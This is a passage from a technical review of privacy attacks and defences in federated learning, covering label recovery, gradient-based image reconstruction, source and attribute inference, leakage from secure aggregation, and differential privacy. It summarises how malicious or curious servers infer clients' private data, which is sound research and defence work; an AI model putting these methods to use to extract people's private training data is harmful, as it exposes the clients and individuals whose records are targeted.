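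Knowing which classes a client holds also reduces the number of label combinations the server must consider for a batch. Eight samples from ten classes can have 24,310 different combinations. If the server knows that the client lacks five of the classes, 495 remain. For a single-class client there is one, leaving only the pixels to recover.

### Repeated labels in a batch

Repeated labels are easy to guess, but they make the samples harder to separate. For example, the table shows the gradients of the output layer's weight rows for an untrained model with four classes and a batch of two samples with features (1, 0) and (0, 1).

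| Labels in the batch | Row A | Row B | Rows C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | (−0.375, 0.125) | (0.125, −0.375) | (0.125, 0.125) |
| A and A | (−0.375, −0.375) | (0.125, 0.125) | (0.125, 0.125) |

In the first batch, subtracting row A from row C gives (0.5, 0), half the features of the first sample. Subtracting row B from row C gives half the features of the second. The server therefore recovers both samples' features exactly. In the second batch, the same subtraction gives (0.5, 0.5), the average of the two samples. Two identical samples with the features (0.5, 0.5) would have produced the same rows.

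In general, if the model gives all classes equal probability and at least one class is absent from the batch, the output layer reveals the average features of each class present. These are the features of each individual sample if no label repeats, and one average for the whole batch if the client has a single class. A trained model gives different samples different probabilities, which weights their features unequally and gives the attacker slightly more information.

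Gradient matching also uses the information that earlier layers contain about the inputs. But if two samples have the same label and the same predicted probabilities, the output layer passes back the same error signal for both. Only their inputs and the units they activate can then distinguish them.

These arguments rest on the formulas. A direct test would reconstruct the same images from batches with different label mixes. Zhu and colleagues state that skewed clients are easier targets because their data are less diverse, but they ran their server-side attacks only on clients from a Dirichlet split with a parameter of 0.5.

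Some attacks do depend on the labels in a batch being different. Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *No More Guessing* that one method, which separates a gradient by label, needs a batch with one sample per class. Their own attack separates samples by input, so a single-class batch should offer no protection. A malicious server sets the weights of the first layer so that its neurons switch on at a series of parallel boundaries, then moves the boundaries over several rounds until each sample lies alone between two of them. The server can then calculate the sample exactly, and an algebraic test confirms that it was alone. The attack assumes that clients take one full-batch step and don't check the model.

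In their sketch experiment, Perifanis and Pavlidis used the batch that should be easiest to separate, with one drawing from each of five classes and a single gradient step. The attack first recovered the five labels, then searched for the images. The reconstructions reproduced the gradient almost perfectly, but their average structural similarity to the private drawings was only 0.13, where 1 means identical. Comparing each reconstruction with a drawing from another class gave 0.055. The client's triangle was a single diagonal stroke, but the attack returned an ordinary triangle.

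The client trained only the output layer, and Perifanis and Pavlidis conclude that many different sketches of a class lead to nearly the same gradient in that layer. They also ran the search with the true labels and got equally poor images. That comparison is weak evidence about the value of knowing the labels, because the attack had already found all five.

### Reconstruction after several local steps

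A FedAvg client returns the sum of many training steps, which doesn't match any single gradient. Du and colleagues let a client train on the same few images for one to eight steps, then ran two attacks, one that searches over pixels and one that searches over the inputs of a pretrained image generator. The table gives LPIPS, a measure of perceived difference that is 0 for identical images. Du and colleagues consider an image unrecognisable if its LPIPS is above 0.1.

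| Images | Attack | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 from CIFAR-10 | Pixels | 0.019 | 0.123 | 0.150 | 0.252 |
| 4 from CIFAR-10 | Generator | 0.075 | 0.095 | 0.155 | 0.198 |
| 8 from CIFAR-100 | Pixels | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.117 | 0.227 |
| 8 from CIFAR-100 | Generator | 0.029 | 0.063 | 0.121 | 0.185 |

Both attacks failed after four steps, and clients in NIID-Bench take hundreds of steps per round. Knowing the client's batch size and other settings hardly helped the attacker. After ten mini-batches of CIFAR-10 images, the pixel attack scored 0.143 with this knowledge and 0.145 without it. Du and colleagues also found that the attacks work only early in training.

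Zhu and colleagues reached a similar result with eight server-side attacks in a simulated federation. With 100 clients, one local pass and batches of ten, most reconstructions of CIFAR images were unrecognisable. The best of the standard pixel searches produced some vaguely recognisable images. With ten clients, each holding ten times as much data, the same search produced blocks of colour.

One attack that used a pretrained generator returned clear images even in the harder settings. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the generator with an untrained one, the images became meaningless, so the clear images had come mainly from the pretrained generator's training data. Du and colleagues saw the same weakness in reconstructed photographs of clocks, which had the right outline but showed the wrong time. For a single-class client, a generator that knows the label can produce a convincing picture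 of the class that reveals nothing beyond the label.

The split also affects leakage through client size, because clients with little data take few steps and are easier targets. With batches of ten, the smallest client in the earlier Dirichlet example would take 31 steps per pass and the largest 157. When Zhu and colleagues used 1,000 clients with about 50 images each and a simple fully connected network, one attack recovered high-quality images. However, that type of network reached only 51% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 73% for a convolutional one, so a developer would have little reason to use it.

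### Source inference

Membership inference is used to determine whether a record was in the training data. Source inference is used to identify which client held a record, assuming it was in the training data. *Source Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (Hu, Salcic and colleagues, 2021) introduced the attack with the example of a shared COVID-19 model. Membership reveals that a person took a test, and the source reveals at which hospital, which could expose people from a high-risk region to discrimination.

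The rule is simple. An honest-but-curious server computes the loss of every returned model on the record $z$ and names the client with the smallest loss:

$$\hat k=\arg\min_k\;\ell(\theta^k,z)$$

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Source Inference Attacks*, derive it from Bayes' rule. Leaving out an average over the other records, the probability that client $k$ held $z$ is

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell_{\text{others}}(z)-\ell(\theta^k,z)}{\gamma}+\ln\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\right),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

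Here $\ell_{\text{others}}$ is the typical loss of models trained without $z$, $\lambda$ is the probability before looking at any model, and $\gamma$ describes how random training is. With four clients, $\lambda$ is 1/4. If all models have the same loss, the probability stays at 25%. If client $k$'s loss is lower by 2.5 and $\gamma$ is 1, the probability rises to 80%.

Label skew easily produces a gap of that size. In the earlier model with four classes and only biases, suppose one client holds only class A and another only class B. Both start with a loss of 1.39 on a record of class A. After one local step the losses are 0.74 and 1.74, and after four steps they are 0.22 and 2.73. The gap widens with each step because the first model gets better at class A while the second gets worse. Under an equal split, every client trains on class A, so the gap can come only from a model fitting its own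 records more closely than similar ones.

Hu and colleagues tested the attack on ten clients, with 100 records from each. The table shows the percentage of records that the server traced to the right client under FedAvg, for three Dirichlet parameters and for one and ten local passes. Random guessing would get 10% right.

| Dataset | α = 100, 1 pass | α = 100, 10 passes | α = 1, 1 pass | α = 1, 10 passes | α = 0.1, 1 pass | α = 0.1, 10 passes |
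|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 19.2 | 18.9 | 28.5 | 28.5 | 53.6 | 51.7 |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 15.6 | 28.2 | 31.4 | 34.8 | 67.1 | 66.2 |
| MNIST | 12.1 | 13.5 | 23.7 | 22.1 | 58.4 | 42.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.6 | 51.1 | 26.3 | 55.8 | 56.8 | 62.5 |
| Label alone (estimate) | 11 | 11 | 29 | 29 | 67 | 67 |

Accuracy rises with skew on every dataset. More local passes raise it substantially on CIFAR-10 with nearly equal clients, make no difference on the synthetic data, and lower it on MNIST at α = 0.1. Hu and colleagues suspect that longer training on MNIST at this setting also makes the models better at other clients' data, which would narrow the gap, but they did not test this. Each figure is the highest in any of 20 rounds, averaged over five runs. A real server could not identify the best round, so it would do somewhat worse.

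### When the label identifies the owner

The last row of the table is an estimate that does not come from the paper. It shows how often a server would pick the right client if it knew every client's label counts, ignored the losses and always picked the client with the most samples of the record's class. The estimate assumes the per-class Dirichlet method and records drawn at random from the pooled data. Testing 100 records from every client, whatever its size, would lower the 67% to roughly 50–60% on the datasets with ten classes. Purchase has 100 classes, so its clients are closer in size and the 67% should hold.

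At α = 0.1, comparing losses is hardly more accurate than guessing the client from the label, which alone would give almost exactly the attack's 66–67% on Purchase. At α = 1, only the CIFAR-10 result with long local training is far above the label estimate. The best evidence that the server can trace individual records is therefore at α = 100, where the label is almost useless for identifying the client and ten local passes still raise accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 51%.

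Hu and colleagues attribute the attack's success to overfitting, which they say comes mainly from skewed data. They measure overfitting as the difference between a local model's accuracy on its own training data and on a test set with all classes. This difference can come from missing classes as well as from memorised records. A client with only deer photographs would show a large difference even if its model had memorised none of them, because the model fails on the other nine classes.

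When each client holds a single class, a sample's label can be enough to identify its client. If ten clients each hold a different class, a deer photograph can have come only from the deer client. The server can learn which client that is through attacks on the output layer, without comparing losses. If 100 clients share ten classes, the label narrows the search to about ten clients. These ten trained on the same class, so the server again depends on one model fitting the record better than the others. In a missing-class split, the label narrows the search less, since it rules out only the clients that lack that class.

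The server can run the attack without receiving full models. If clients send gradients, the server can apply each one to the global model and compare the results. On CIFAR-10, this traced 18%, 29% and 58% of records at α = 100, 1 and 0.1. A model can memorise little in one gradient step, which again suggests that labels explain most of the increase. If clients send only predictions on public data, the server can train a separate model to imitate each client. With CIFAR-100 images and one pass over the private data, attack accuracy rose from 18% at α = 100 to 40% at α = 0.1.

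### Images generated by another client

A client can also attack, although it sees only the shared model. A 2017 attack by Hitaj and colleagues, which Zhu and colleagues describe and re-test, uses a generative adversarial network. In this network, a generator makes images from random noise, a discriminator classifies images as real or generated, and the two improve by training against each other.

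The attacker picks a class to imitate and uses the shared model as a discriminator, adding an output for fake images. It then trains a generator until the shared model assigns the generated images to that class. As other clients improve the shared model, the generated images improve too. When Zhu and colleagues ran the attack on MNIST with ten clients, the generator produced recognisable threes after three rounds. With 100 clients the images were worse but still readable, and on CIFAR-10 the attack failed. They consider the attack unrealistic because a client has no authority to add an output to the shared model.

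These images show what the shared model has learned about a class, so how much they reveal depends on which clients hold that class. Under an equal split, a generated image of a three blends everyone's handwriting and exposes nobody in particular. If one client holds all the threes, the images reflect that client's data alone. In face recognition, where each class is a person, a typical image of the class is a picture of that person. These conclusions follow from how the attack works, but Zhu and colleagues did not compare splits in their test.

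A server could use the same idea to target one client. Zhu and colleagues mention a method whose discriminator also learns which client's data an image resembles, but they did not test it.

### Inferring attributes in regression

*Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks* (Diana, Marfoq and colleagues, 2024) studies attacks on models that predict a number instead of a class. The attacker knows most of each record, including the number to predict, and wants one missing attribute, such as a person's gender. It can try each possible value in the client's model and choose the one that gives the smallest loss.

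For a linear model and an attribute with the values 0 and 1, they prove a lower bound on the accuracy. Let $E$ be the model's mean squared error on the client's data and $w$ the weight of the attribute. The two possible predictions differ by $w$, so the attacker chooses wrongly only if the model's error on that record is at least $|w|/2$. Its squared error is then at least $w^2/4$, which can be true of no more than a fraction $4E/w^2$ of the records:

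$$\text{accuracy}\;\ge\;1-\frac{4E}{w^2}$$

With a weight of 1 and an error of 0.05, the attacker gets at least 80% right. This lower bound rises as the model fits the client's data more closely, so the attacker wants the model that the client would have trained alone. A passive server uses the last model the client returned. A malicious server stops sending the shared model and keeps returning the client's own model, slightly altered, for further training.

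Diana and colleagues trained a neural network with ten clients to predict the incomes of people in Louisiana. The passive attack inferred gender correctly for 75% of the records, compared with 60% for an older attack that matches gradients. After 50 extra rounds, the malicious server inferred it correctly for 94%. Every attack became more accurate as skew increased.

This skew is in how income relates to gender, not in the labels. Diana and colleagues divided the records into two groups, one with men earning above the median and women earning at or below it, and the other with the rest. Half the clients drew mostly on the first group and half on the second. All clients can then have the same range of incomes and the same share of women, but a high income suggests a man in one half of the clients and a woman in the other. In the figures above, 90% of a client's records come from its main group.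 Anyone who knew which group that was could guess gender from income with 90% accuracy without a model, and only the malicious server did better.

The experiment therefore shows that attribute inference becomes easier when the link between the attribute and the target differs between clients. It does not show what happens when clients have different proportions of high and low incomes. Attributes can also leak without skew, as when the passive attack inferred whether a person smoked with 96% accuracy on medical bills split evenly at random between two clients.

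For a linear classifier with two classes, by contrast, Diana and colleagues explain that choosing the attribute value with the smaller loss amounts to inferring the attribute from the label alone. If the model links high income with men, the attack labels every high earner a man and every low earner a woman. It would therefore assign the same gender to every record of a single-class client.

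## Leakage when updates are summed or noised

Nearly every attack described so far needs a single client's update. Clients can protect their updates by encrypting them so that the server learns only the sum, or by adding random noise before sending them. Researchers also test gradient compression, in which clients send only the largest changes, as a defence.

### What the sum reveals

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that gives the server the sum of the clients' updates but not the individual updates. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz, 2023) describes a version in which each client adds a secret number, called a mask, to every entry of its weighted update. The clients' masks in each round add up to zero, and the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number, like hours on a clock.

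Suppose the numbers wrap at 1,000 and three clients have the values 12, 5 and 8 for one parameter. Their masks are 700, 450 and 850, which add up to 2,000 and so wrap to zero. The server receives 712, 455 and 858, which look random. Their sum is 2,025, which wraps to the true total of 25.

The masks don't change the averaged model, so the protocol doesn't reduce accuracy. *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) states the formal guarantee that even if the server colludes with some of the clients, it learns nothing about the others' updates beyond their sum. Protocols commonly tolerate collusion by up to half of the clients.

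The sum still contains label information. If each client takes one full-batch step, averaging the earlier formula for the bias gradient over the clients gives

$$\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}\,g^k_{b_j}=\bar p_j-S_j$$

where $\bar p_j$ is now the model's mean probability for class $j$ on all samples in the round, and $S_j$ is the share of class $j$ among those samples. With an untrained model that gives every class the same probability, the server can calculate the group's label shares exactly.

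A group's label shares often reveal little about its individual clients. Ten clients that each hold a different one of ten classes form a balanced group, and so do ten clients with equal shares of every class. Both groups give the server the same bias gradient, so secure aggregation can hide even single-class clients if the server knows nothing else about them.

Summing updates hides less when a round has few clients. If $K$ clients of equal size take part and class $j$ makes up a share $S_j$ of their combined samples, each client's own share of class $j$ is at least $1-K(1-S_j)$. When 95% of the combined samples are in one class, that minimum is 90% for two clients and 50% for ten. In a federation of two, either client can also subtract its own update from the sum to get the other's exactly.

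If only one client is known to hold a class, the group's total for that class reveals that client's record count, however many clients take part. For example, if only one shop in a federation sells skis, and skis make up 4% of the group's 9,000 records, that shop has 360 records of ski sales.

### Inference from aggregated updates alone

An attacker who sees only the global model can estimate how many clients hold a class. In *Eavesdrop the Composition Proportion of Training Labels in Federated Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2019), a participant compares successive global models with reference updates from its own auxiliary data. On MNIST, training on a digit raised the weights into that digit's output by about 3.00 on average, and training on a different digit lowered them by about 0.25.

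Suppose ten clients hold two digits each, giving 20 client-digit pairs. If no client holds a seven, the weights for seven should change by 20 × (−0.25) = −5 in total. If one client does, the total is 3.00 − 19 × 0.25 = −1.75, and if two do, it is +1.5. The total is negative even when one client holds a seven, so the attacker has to compare it with −5 instead of checking its sign. The attack assumes that the same label causes similar changes at every client, and the attacker must know roughly how many labels a client holds. Wang, Xu and colleagues point out that detecting a label that only one person has also reveals that this person took part in the round.

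*Breaking Secure Aggregation* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2024) applied two of the earlier label recovery attacks, iLRG and LLG, to summed updates from five clients with 1,024 samples each. iLRG scored 98.5% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, but only 24.5% on CIFAR-10, while LLG scored 9.3% and 3% respectively. The score seems to count a class as correct only if the estimated number of samples is exact, because LLG scored 0% on a dataset with two classes. An estimate off by one sample in 500 would then fail, so the low scores don't rule out leakage of the group's class shares.

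In tests where each client took a single training step, the paper's own attack recovered every individual client's labels with 100% accuracy, but it needs a malicious server. The server sends each client a slightly different model, with a few parameters altered, so that it can separate the clients' contributions after they are summed. Clients can block attacks of this kind by checking that they all received the same model. In *Armadillo* (2025), each client sends a short fingerprint of its model to the parties that help decrypt the sum, and those parties exclude any client whose fingerprint differs from the majority's.

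### Rounds with different clients

The server usually knows which clients took part in each round, so it can compare rounds to infer what each client holds. Suppose three clients with equal amounts of data take part in pairs, and class A makes up 50% of the data from clients 1 and 2, 50% from clients 1 and 3, and 0% from clients 2 and 3. Then client 1 must hold only class A, and the other two must hold none of it.

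Kerkouche and colleagues used this principle to build a passive attack. In each round, the server uses auxiliary data to train a linear model that condenses an update into a few numbers. Because the model is linear, its output for the summed update is the sum of its outputs for the clients' updates, and the server can solve for each client's part across many rounds. The attack identified clients whose data contained a particular record and clients that sabotaged training. The experiments did not cover label shares, but an estimate of a bias gradient is also linear in the updates, so the same method should apply.

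The clients' contributions also change as the model learns, which adds error to the equations. To solve them exactly, the server needs at least as many rounds as there are clients, with different combinations of participants. Hospitals that all take part in every round produce the same equation each time, while phones that join only once add new unknowns in every round. Federations are therefore most exposed when the server repeatedly draws different subsets from a moderate number of clients. *Armadillo* mentions a remedy from earlier work, which partitions the clients to control which of them appear together in a sum.

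### Measuring the leak in bits

Elkordy and colleagues measured how much a sum reveals with mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity gives away about another. For $N$ i.i.d. clients that each take one step on a batch of $B$ samples, the sum reveals at most

$$\frac{C\,d^*}{(N-1)B}+\frac{d^*}{2}\ln\frac{N}{N-1}$$

about one client's update in a round. Here $C$ is a constant and $d^*$ is the number of independent directions in which the gradients vary. When the number of clients rises from 2 to 20, the second term falls from $0.35\,d^*$ to $0.026\,d^*$. The bound on the total leak grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

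In their FedAvg experiments, the estimated leak per round was below 0.1% of the information in a client's dataset once more than 20 clients took part. More local passes increased the leak. They also split CIFAR-10 among clients using a Dirichlet parameter α of 1, 10 and 100, and using identical distributions. The leak fell as the number of clients rose at every level of skew. They followed the method of Hsu and colleagues, so a typical client at α = 1 would lack about half the classes. They did not test single-class clients.

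These small percentages are fractions of the information in whole images. A CIFAR-10 image contains an estimated 1,403 bits, so a client with 1,000 images has 1.4 million bits, and 0.1% of that is about 1,400 bits. The exact number of images in each of ten classes takes at most 71 bits. A 0.1% leak could therefore include the client's complete label mix, although the measurement does not show which information leaks.

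Elkordy and colleagues also note that if one client changes parameters that no other client changes, the sum reveals that client's changes to them. They consider this unlikely for i.i.d. clients, but some training methods for skewed clients, such as FedLC, are designed to leave the output rows of absent classes unchanged. If only one client holds a class, the summed row for that class is then that client's own change. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) proposes a protocol that reveals an entry of the sum only if enough clients contributed to it.

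### Differential privacy and its budget

Differential privacy limits how much any output can depend on one part of the data. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Clipping for Federated Learning*, give the standard definition. A randomised algorithm $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring datasets $D$ and $D'$ and any set of outputs $S$,

$$P(M(D)\in S)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D')\in S)+\delta$$

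Neighbouring datasets may differ in one record or in all the data of one client, depending on what the system should protect. A smaller privacy budget $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a record was in the data. If δ is negligible, seeing an output can raise this to at most 73% at ε = 1 and at most 99.3% at ε = 5.

Clients usually meet the definition by clipping and noise. Clipping shrinks an update to a maximum length $c$ if it is longer:

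$$\Delta\cdot\min\left(1,\frac{c}{\|\Delta\|}\right)$$

The algorithm then adds random noise to every parameter, in proportion to $c/\varepsilon$. If the server adds the noise, clients have to trust the server with their updates. In local differential privacy, each client adds its own noise, which protects the client from the server but puts far more noise into the average. Secure aggregation reduces the extra noise, because the clients' noise only has to be large enough in total.

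Elkordy and colleagues tested summing and noise together on MNIST with a linear model of about 7,850 parameters. They clipped the summed update to a length of 1 and then added noise. The next table shows the leakage as a percentage of the information in a client's dataset.

| Clients | Leak at ε = 5,000 | Leak at ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.234% | 0.056% |
| 1,000 | 0.046% | 0.034% |

With 1,000 clients, noise reduces the leak only slightly, but accuracy falls from above 90% at ε = 5,000 to below 50% at ε = 10. This is because the noise is much larger than the update. By their formula, the noise on each parameter at ε = 10 has a standard deviation of 0.38, so the whole noise vector has a length of about 34, compared with at most 1 for the update.

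### Label inference from noised or compressed updates

Ma and colleagues tested their attack, which estimates label shares from a model's accuracy on each class, against local differential privacy. The table gives the Manhattan distance between the estimated and true label shares, and the accuracy of the victim's model.

| ε | Maximum ratio of probabilities, $e^\varepsilon$ | Attack's distance | Model accuracy |
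|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.26 | 50.5% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.16 | 77.3% |
| 5 | 148 | 0.15 | 85.7% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 0.14 | 87.8% |
| 40 | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 0.13 | 88.6% |

Reducing ε from 40 to 5 lowers accuracy by three points and barely affects the attack. At ε = 1, the attack's error is double its value at ε = 40, but the model loses 38 points of accuracy. The paper does not specify the dataset or split for these results, so the error of guessing equal shares is unknown. If the clients were like the Dirichlet clients in the paper's other experiments, that error would be at least 0.5, and the attack would still be far better than guessing at ε = 1. If they were like the nearly balanced clients, it would be about 0.05, and the attack would be worse than guessing.

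This attack resists noise partly because it does not read individual weights. A noised model that still classifies well also reveals which classes the client trained on. The server can add the same noise to its simulated clients if it knows ε. At ε = 1, Ma and colleagues found that attacks on the output layer, including *Decaf*, lost more accuracy than theirs.

Nakarmi and colleagues tested Fed-Listing, an attack that reads the output layer, on the citation network Cora. They report its error as a Jensen–Shannon divergence.

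- **Differential privacy:** the model became more accurate as ε rose, and so did the attack, except at ε = 2 and 3, where it did worse. Fed-Listing's results vary a great deal between runs, so this dip may be chance.
- **Noisy gradients:** model accuracy fell from 70.1% with a noise level of 0.5 to 47.3% with a noise level of 3. The attack was moderately successful at intermediate levels and broke down from about 2.5, where the model was also failing.
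- **Gradient compression:** accuracy was 54.7% when clients sent the largest 10% of the changes and 72.5% when they sent everything. The attack did worst when clients sent about half, with a divergence of 0.118.

A divergence of 0.118 corresponds to a Manhattan distance between about 0.24 and 0.97, depending on the label mixes and the logarithm. The paper's divergences are also inconsistent with its distances elsewhere. Nakarmi and colleagues conclude that weak defences barely hinder the attack and strong ones destroy the model. Compression gave the best compromise in their tests.

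The output-layer formula suggests that compression hides the labels outside a client's main class. In the earlier four-class example, class A has the largest entry in the bias gradient of both the single-class and the dominant-class client. If each client sends only that entry, the server learns each client's main class but can no longer tell whether the other three classes are rare or absent.

### Label skew and the cost of noise

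Clipping can change the model that training settles on when clients disagree. In the earlier model with one parameter, the steps of client 1 (+0.25) and client 2 (−0.75) cancel at the best value, $P(A)=75\%$, because client 1 has three times the data. If clipping limits every step to 0.25, client 2's step shrinks by two thirds, and the model settles at $P(A)=92\%$ instead, even with a single local step and no noise.

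Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of clipping alone, with the limit set at half the average update length. On EMNIST, clipping lowered the accuracy of AlexNet, an image network, by 0.19% with i.i.d. clients and 3.6% with non-i.i.d. clients. On CIFAR-10, the drops were 4.8% and 7.3%. But clipping did little harm to several popular deep networks, even with very different clients, because their clients' updates were similar.

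Clipping can also reduce client drift. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three clients whose shared optimum is at 0. Clipping moves FedAvg's endpoint from 1.44 to 0.67 with unlimited local training, but from 0 to 0.5 with a single local step.

Noise has no such benefit, because its size depends on the length of the individual updates, while the progress of the shared model depends on the length of their average. The average of ten updates of length 1 has length 1 if they all point in the same direction, but only 0.32 if they are at right angles to each other. The noise is the same in both cases, so relative to the average it is about three times as large when the updates are at right angles.

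Experiments on extreme splits agree with this reasoning, though they do not isolate the effect of skew. *Lossless Privacy-Preserving Aggregation for Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025) tested a system without a server, using clients with two classes each and a Dirichlet split with a parameter of 0.1. It attributes a large loss of accuracy to noise that makes clients' gradients differ more. *Local Layer-wise Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) tested 100 CIFAR-10 clients with three or four classes each. Setting the noise layer by layer gave 38.1% higher accuracy than adding noise to the full model. The gap was 80.5% on a Dirichlet split with a parameter of 0.01. If that figure is in percentage points, adding noise to the full model gave less than 20% accuracy on that split.

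### Protecting records and protecting clients

A client's label mix can leak even if differential privacy protects each of its records. Zhang and colleagues distinguish sample-level privacy, which hides whether one record was in the data, from client-level privacy, which hides whether a whole client took part. They recommend sample-level privacy when the clients are a few organisations with large datasets, such as hospitals, and client-level privacy when they are phones.

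Changing a client's label mix means changing many records. A client with 900 samples would have to replace 810 of them to go from a single class to a balanced mix of ten. A guarantee of ε for one record weakens to 810ε for 810 records. Even a very strict record-level budget of 0.01 becomes 8.1, which allows an output to be about 3,300 times as likely under one mix as under the other.

An attack can fail even when the privacy guarantee is weak. *Dissecting Distribution Inference* (2022) trained models with record-level privacy budgets of 1.0 and 0.12 and tried to infer the overall make-up of their training data. The attacks became less accurate as the budget became stricter, but the paper notes that differential privacy by itself does not guarantee protection against this kind of inference.

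Client-level privacy covers the label mix because it treats all of a client's data as the protected unit, but it requires much more noise. *Subject Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (2022) tested attacks that try to infer whether a person's data are anywhere in the federation. Local noise that protected whole clients removed the risk completely, but accuracy fell so far that the paper calls the method impractical. Record-level noise gave the least protection.

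Whether a federation can tolerate client-level noise depends largely on how many clients it has. Averaging over $K$ clients reduces independent noise by a factor of $\sqrt K$, which is 100 for 10,000 phones but only 2 for four hospitals. Kerkouche and colleagues give this as a reason why companies in small federations are reluctant to use differential privacy. Small federations also gain the least from secure aggregation, because a sum over four hospitals hides each hospital's update poorly.

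### Anonymous updates

Another defence hides who sent each update. A trusted intermediary, the shuffler, collects the clients' noised updates and passes them on in random order. Riya, Kotevska and Sun (2026) show in *IntraShuffler* that the shuffled updates still have a structure that depends on each client's data. They simulated 200 clients, each with its own privacy budget between 0.5 and 8. The server had the budget behind each update because it used the budgets to give noisier updates less weight.

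The attack first trains a network to remove noise, using artificial pairs of clean and noised updates. A second model, trained on auxiliary data, then predicts a coarse property of the client's data, such as its class mix or whether a household uses electricity mostly by day or by night. The server can also link updates from different rounds if the updates point in similar directions. Removing the noise raised the accuracy of this linking from 18% to 76%.

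The table shows the accuracy of the predicted property. In the last column, the shuffler also swaps individual parameter values between clients with similar budgets, which breaks up each client's update but leaves the sum of the updates unchanged.

| Client's budget | Noise only | Noise and shuffled updates | Noise and shuffled parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε up to 1 | 41% | 38% | 32% |
| ε between 1 and 4 | 63% | 55% | 34% |
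| ε above 4 | 81% | 72% | 36% |
| Overall | 78% | 69% | 33% |

Anonymity alone helped little, especially for clients with large budgets. Riya and colleagues describe the results with shuffled parameters as close to random guessing. Three of their four datasets record electricity use, so the experiments are stronger evidence about differences between clients in general than about label mixes. Parameter shuffling also needs several clients with similar budgets in the same round. If every client chooses a different budget and the shuffler does not merge their groups, no client's parameters are mixed with another's, and the server again sees each complete update.
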